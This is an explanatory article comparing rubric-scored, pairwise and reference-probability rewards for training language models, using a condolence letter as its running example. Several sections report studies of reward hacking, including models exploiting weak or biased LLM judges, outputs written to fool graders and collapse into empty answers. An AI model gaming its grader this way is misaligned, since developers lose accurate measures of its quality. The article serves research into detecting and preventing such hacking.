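When no rule can measure quality, developers usually have a language model score an output against a rubric, choose the better of two outputs, or calculate the probability it assigns to a stored reference text. All three methods still use some fixed rules. The following prompt illustrates how they differ: "Write a condolence letter of at most 120 words to my neighbour Tom, whose wife Ruth has died. He isn't religious. Ruth and I often talked about her garden."

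### Scoring a letter against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, had a language model write a rubric for each prompt before training. If item $j$ has the weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when an LLM judge finds that the output meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward during training is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

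A rubric for the condolence letter might have five items. The weights below come from Gunjal and colleagues, who gave essential items 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

| Criterion | Weight | Can a program check it? | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Ruth's name | 1.0 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Has at most 120 words | 0.7 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Recalls something specific about Ruth | 1.0 | No | Met | Not met |
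| Avoids religious consolation | 0.9 | Only in part | Met | Met |
| Offers practical help | 0.3 | No | Not met | Met |

Letter A scores 3.6/3.9, or 0.92, and letter B scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. A developer can use these scores as rewards in GRPO or make letter A the chosen output in a preference pair. The weights and the formula are fixed rules, but the judge decides the verdict on every item, including the two that a program could check.

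Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. It did best overall, although less of the process is rule-based. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, the score improved by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than a rubric for each prompt.

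In a further experiment, the team trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that hadn't seen a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen one | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

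The reference answers matter about as much as the rubrics. Rating against a reference alone worked almost as well as using a rubric written without one, and combining the two added about four points. For a condolence letter, someone would first have to supply a good example, and a rubric based on it might penalise good letters of another kind.

### Giving the checkable items to a program

A program can score the rubric items that have a definite target. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes RLR³, a system that does this for models that answer questions about images. Its rubrics label each item as checkable or not. For a checkable item, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the stored target. An LLM judge scores the other items 0, 0.5 or 1.

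For the condolence letter, the extracting model would copy out the name of the person who died, and the program would compare it with "Ruth". The model isn't given the stored target, so it can't copy the right name from it when the letter contains the wrong one. The program must check only a value taken from the response. Otherwise, a developer could ask a model "Is this letter comforting?" and have the program check that the answer is "true", which would look like a rule but leave the whole judgement to the model.

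RLR³ also uses rules to combine the items into a reward. The reward is zero if a response fails an essential item or only partly meets two essential items, so extra details can't make up for a serious fault. The reward is also zero if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages.

Training with RLR³ gave average scores of 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, depending on the training data. Standard RLVR gave 76.4 to 77.4, and the model scored 73.5 before either kind of training. The team used these same benchmarks to choose the best saved version of each model, so the scores for both methods are probably a little high.

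The researchers also tested the grader on 1,000 bad responses and measured how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Kind of response | With program checks | Without program checks |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The program checks reduced every kind of error, but only modestly, probably because the program depends on a model to extract the value. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed. When responses were written to fool the grader, the false-positive rate was 21.4% on the checkable items and 13.7% on the judged ones. The two sets of items differ, so this doesn't show that judging is safer, but a deterministic comparison clearly doesn't protect against a bad extraction.

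About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data had a checkable target. The share would be lower for most creative writing.

### Choosing between two letters

A judge can also compare two letters without a list of criteria. It reads the prompt and both letters and picks the better one, which becomes the chosen output in a preference pair. A learned reward model, like the ones SkillWeave uses for open-ended dialogue, doesn't need a list either. It scores each letter separately, and the one with the higher score is chosen.

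LLM judges sometimes favour a text because of its position, so developers often run each comparison twice with the order reversed and keep the pair only if the same text wins both times. This filter is a rule, but it tests only consistency, so a judge that always prefers the longer text would pass it every time.

A rule can also help to train the judge that grades stories. Li and colleagues started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories for which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders, but its verdicts were consistent and matched the screenwriters' choices on only about 1,400 pairs. The team fine-tuned a smaller judge on Gemini's reasoning for those pairs, then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on others where several models agreed. The judge received +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't, which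 is ordinary answer matching with a reader's preference as the reference answer.

Motwani and colleagues combine comparisons with a rubric in a method called Rubric Curriculum RL. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of outputs in a group on one criterion at a time. An output's reward on that criterion is the share of its comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

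Suppose the criteria for the condolence letter are warmth, then specific memories, then plain language. Once all three are active, plain language has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. In a group of five, a letter that wins all four comparisons on warmth, two on memories and one on plain language earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.5. Because the target keeps changing, the model has less time to exploit any one criterion.

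People preferred stories from the trained Qwen3-4B to those from the original model 70.5% of the time. On a benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained against a fixed rubric won 57.5%. With the fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate did not improve consistently. On another writing benchmark, the advantage over the fixed rubric was much smaller (80.9 versus 80.3).

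The method depends on a model's ability to recognise better stories than it usually writes. To test this, the team had models choose the best of several of their own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and the size of the model. This supports the idea that judging stories is easier than writing them, at least when GPT-5.2 evaluates the results.

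### The probability of a reference letter

The third substitute needs a stored letter but no separate judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls its version VeriFree. For the condolence letter, it would work as follows.

1. The model writes its reasoning about the letter, such as "mention the garden and avoid religion", and stops before the letter itself.
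2. A program adds the stored letter after the reasoning.
3. The model calculates the probability of each token in the stored letter, given everything before it.
4. The program multiplies these probabilities to get the reward.

Reasoning gets a higher reward when it makes the stored letter more likely. The training update also increases the probability of the stored letter in proportion to that reward.

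For a short answer with only one correct form, VeriFree is equivalent to exact matching without randomly sampling the answer. If the model would write the reference answer 30% of the time after a given chain of reasoning, an exact-match verifier would give an average reward of 0.3 over many attempts. VeriFree gives 0.3 immediately, so the training signal is less noisy.

Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a trained verifier model supplied the reward. The two methods did about equally well with smaller models. However, all the reference answers in the training data had fewer than seven tokens.

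Multiplying probabilities is hopeless for a letter. If a letter has 150 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the product is about $7 \times 10^{-46}$. *RLPR* (2025) uses the average instead:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. The paper compares the sequences (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which differ only slightly in their first token. The second product is five times the first, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

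Averaging solves the numerical problem but still ties the reward to one text. If the stored letter mentions the garden, planning to mention it might raise the probability of ten tokens from 0.1 to 0.7, which adds 0.04 to the average over 150 tokens. A plan to recall Ruth's sense of humour could lead to an equally good letter without raising the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. They report that on general questions, which unlike the letter had right answers, RLPR's reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one.

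The reference text and the arithmetic are fixed in this method, but the probabilities come from the model being trained. The reward therefore isn't strictly rule-based, even though the method uses no judge.

### A wrong verdict and a missing criterion

A rubric score can be misleading because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. If a condolence letter describes Ruth only as "a wonderful person" and the judge credits this as a specific memory, a better judge would fix the mistake. But if a letter meets all five criteria and adds, "At least you'll have more time to travel," a better judge would still give it full marks, because no criterion covers the remark.

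In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models applied the same rubrics to the results. Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had started to credit since the last check were rejected by all three panel members.

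| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Testing GPT-4o-mini before training would have understated the problem. It wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. Training concentrated on the criteria GPT-4o-mini was likely to credit by mistake, so these made up a much larger share of the newly credited criteria.

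The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36%, the judge marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it assumed something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

To look for criteria missing from the rubrics, the team had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. When given the medical rubrics, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics, the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

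On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. A likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list facts that an answer should include, but nobody can list every way it might be misleading or too long.

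The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the team did not retrain with different rubrics. They also ran each setting only once, and all the judges were language models. The rubric-free judges could be wrong, but a simple length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for shorter answers, because LLM judges often favour long ones. A better training judge still helped, with overall quality in medicine falling by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one.

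These results weaken the evidence from HealthBench in *Rubrics as Rewards*. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in that experiment and graded the main results. HealthBench is also based on rubrics, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the HealthBench score of the model trained with the strong judge kept rising until the end of training. A model's HealthBench score can therefore rise while judges without a rubric rate its answers as worse than before.

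Adding negative criteria to a rubric may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria, called pitfalls, from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that model-written pitfalls are too vague to catch the mistakes a model actually makes.

A poor rubric can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had small models write their own rubrics, then choose the better of two responses. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. With randomly chosen rubrics it was right 62.4% of the time, so self-written rubrics barely helped on average. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the right response from the wrong one, so the gap between good and bad rubrics is larger than a developer could expect to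 exploit. *C2* trains the judge to recognise and ignore misleading rubrics, which raised the Qwen judge's accuracy on the full benchmark from 81.3% to 87.8%.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges accept outputs that contain no answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers tested judges with meaningless symbols and generic opening phrases in place of answers. The average acceptance rate ranged from under 10% to about 80%, depending on the model, and larger judges didn't reliably accept fewer of these outputs. A rule that rejects empty or very short outputs would catch some of these cases but not a generic paragraph of normal length.

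This weakness can cause models to collapse during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained on maths problems with a pass-or-fail judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into producing empty outputs. The judges in these tests were checking answers that had a reference, so a judge would have even less to base its verdict on when assessing a condolence letter, which has none.

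*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a rubric judge. Gupta and Joshi report that models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. A short training run can therefore look safe only because the model hasn't yet begun to exploit a bias.

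### Reasoning judges, checklists and audits

Defenders of learned graders reply that better judges and regular checks can control these problems. The evidence partly supports them.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict are harder to exploit, but training with them can still produce misleadingly high scores. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models exploited judges without reasoning at every size tested. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger "gold" judge, but they had learned to produce outputs that fooled that judge too. These outputs reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

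Developers can also train a judge on examples that have fooled it. In another experiment from the review, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse caused by them. A new search still found outputs that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with a checklist-based judge were better than those trained with specialised reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on a standard test.

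Audits check training outputs for signs of reward hacking. In the testbed with planted biases, an auditing agent that had no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which hacking occurred. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less compute and needs no other model. They have the model in training write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. Across their four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising. But because it tracks the rubric score, it can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric.

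A developer can also test the grader before using it. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damage one property of a response, for example by deleting required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good grader should prefer the original. For the condolence letter, the developer might delete the sentence about Ruth's garden.

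The team uses these tests to choose between graders, each a program that combines a language model's scores on several criteria. They select the grader that does best on its weakest property. Suppose one grader detects missing content 95% of the time, irrelevant material 90% and unsupported claims 55%, while another manages 80%, 78% and 75%. The first has the higher average (80% compared with 78%), but the team would select the second because the first is barely better than chance at detecting unsupported claims.

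The selected grader identifies one weakness in a draft, the model revises it once, and the grader decides whether to keep the revision. Accepted repairs can become general instructions in the model's harness (the memory and other supporting material around it). The system periodically proposes new graders based on completed tasks, and a new one must beat the current one on the same tests. None of these steps changes any model weights.

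Across six open-ended benchmarks, the method's answers beat the model's ordinary answers in 59.00% of comparisons for Qwen3-8B and 57.19% for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the gain came from the single revision. The method might also suit training, since the draft and the accepted revision form a natural preference pair, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. The method can detect only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include, a limitation it shares with rubrics.

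### Who grades what in published recipes

Developers of large open models use both rules and learned graders. DeepSeek-R1 relied on rules for maths and code and added reward models for general prompts only late in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and used a language model to grade general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar division with an extra category. After a stage of reinforcement learning on maths and code problems with verifiers, a general stage covers more than 20 kinds of task. Rules check whether a response follows instructions and formats that a program can test. If a task has a reference answer but no strict format, another language model scores the response against the reference. A reward model trained on human preferences grades the rest.

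*Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, divides prompts by domain. Programs check maths answers, run code against tests and verify that responses meet explicit constraints. For general chat, an LLM judge scores each response from 0 to 1, using a reference answer where one exists.

A condolence letter with a 120-word limit is partly a constraint task and partly general chat. If the developer treats it as a constraint task, a program counts the words, but nothing checks whether the letter is kind. If the developer treats it as general chat, a judge has to estimate a word count that a program could get exactly right. Dividing the rubric's items between the two, as RLR³ does, would let the program count the words and the judge assess the tone.
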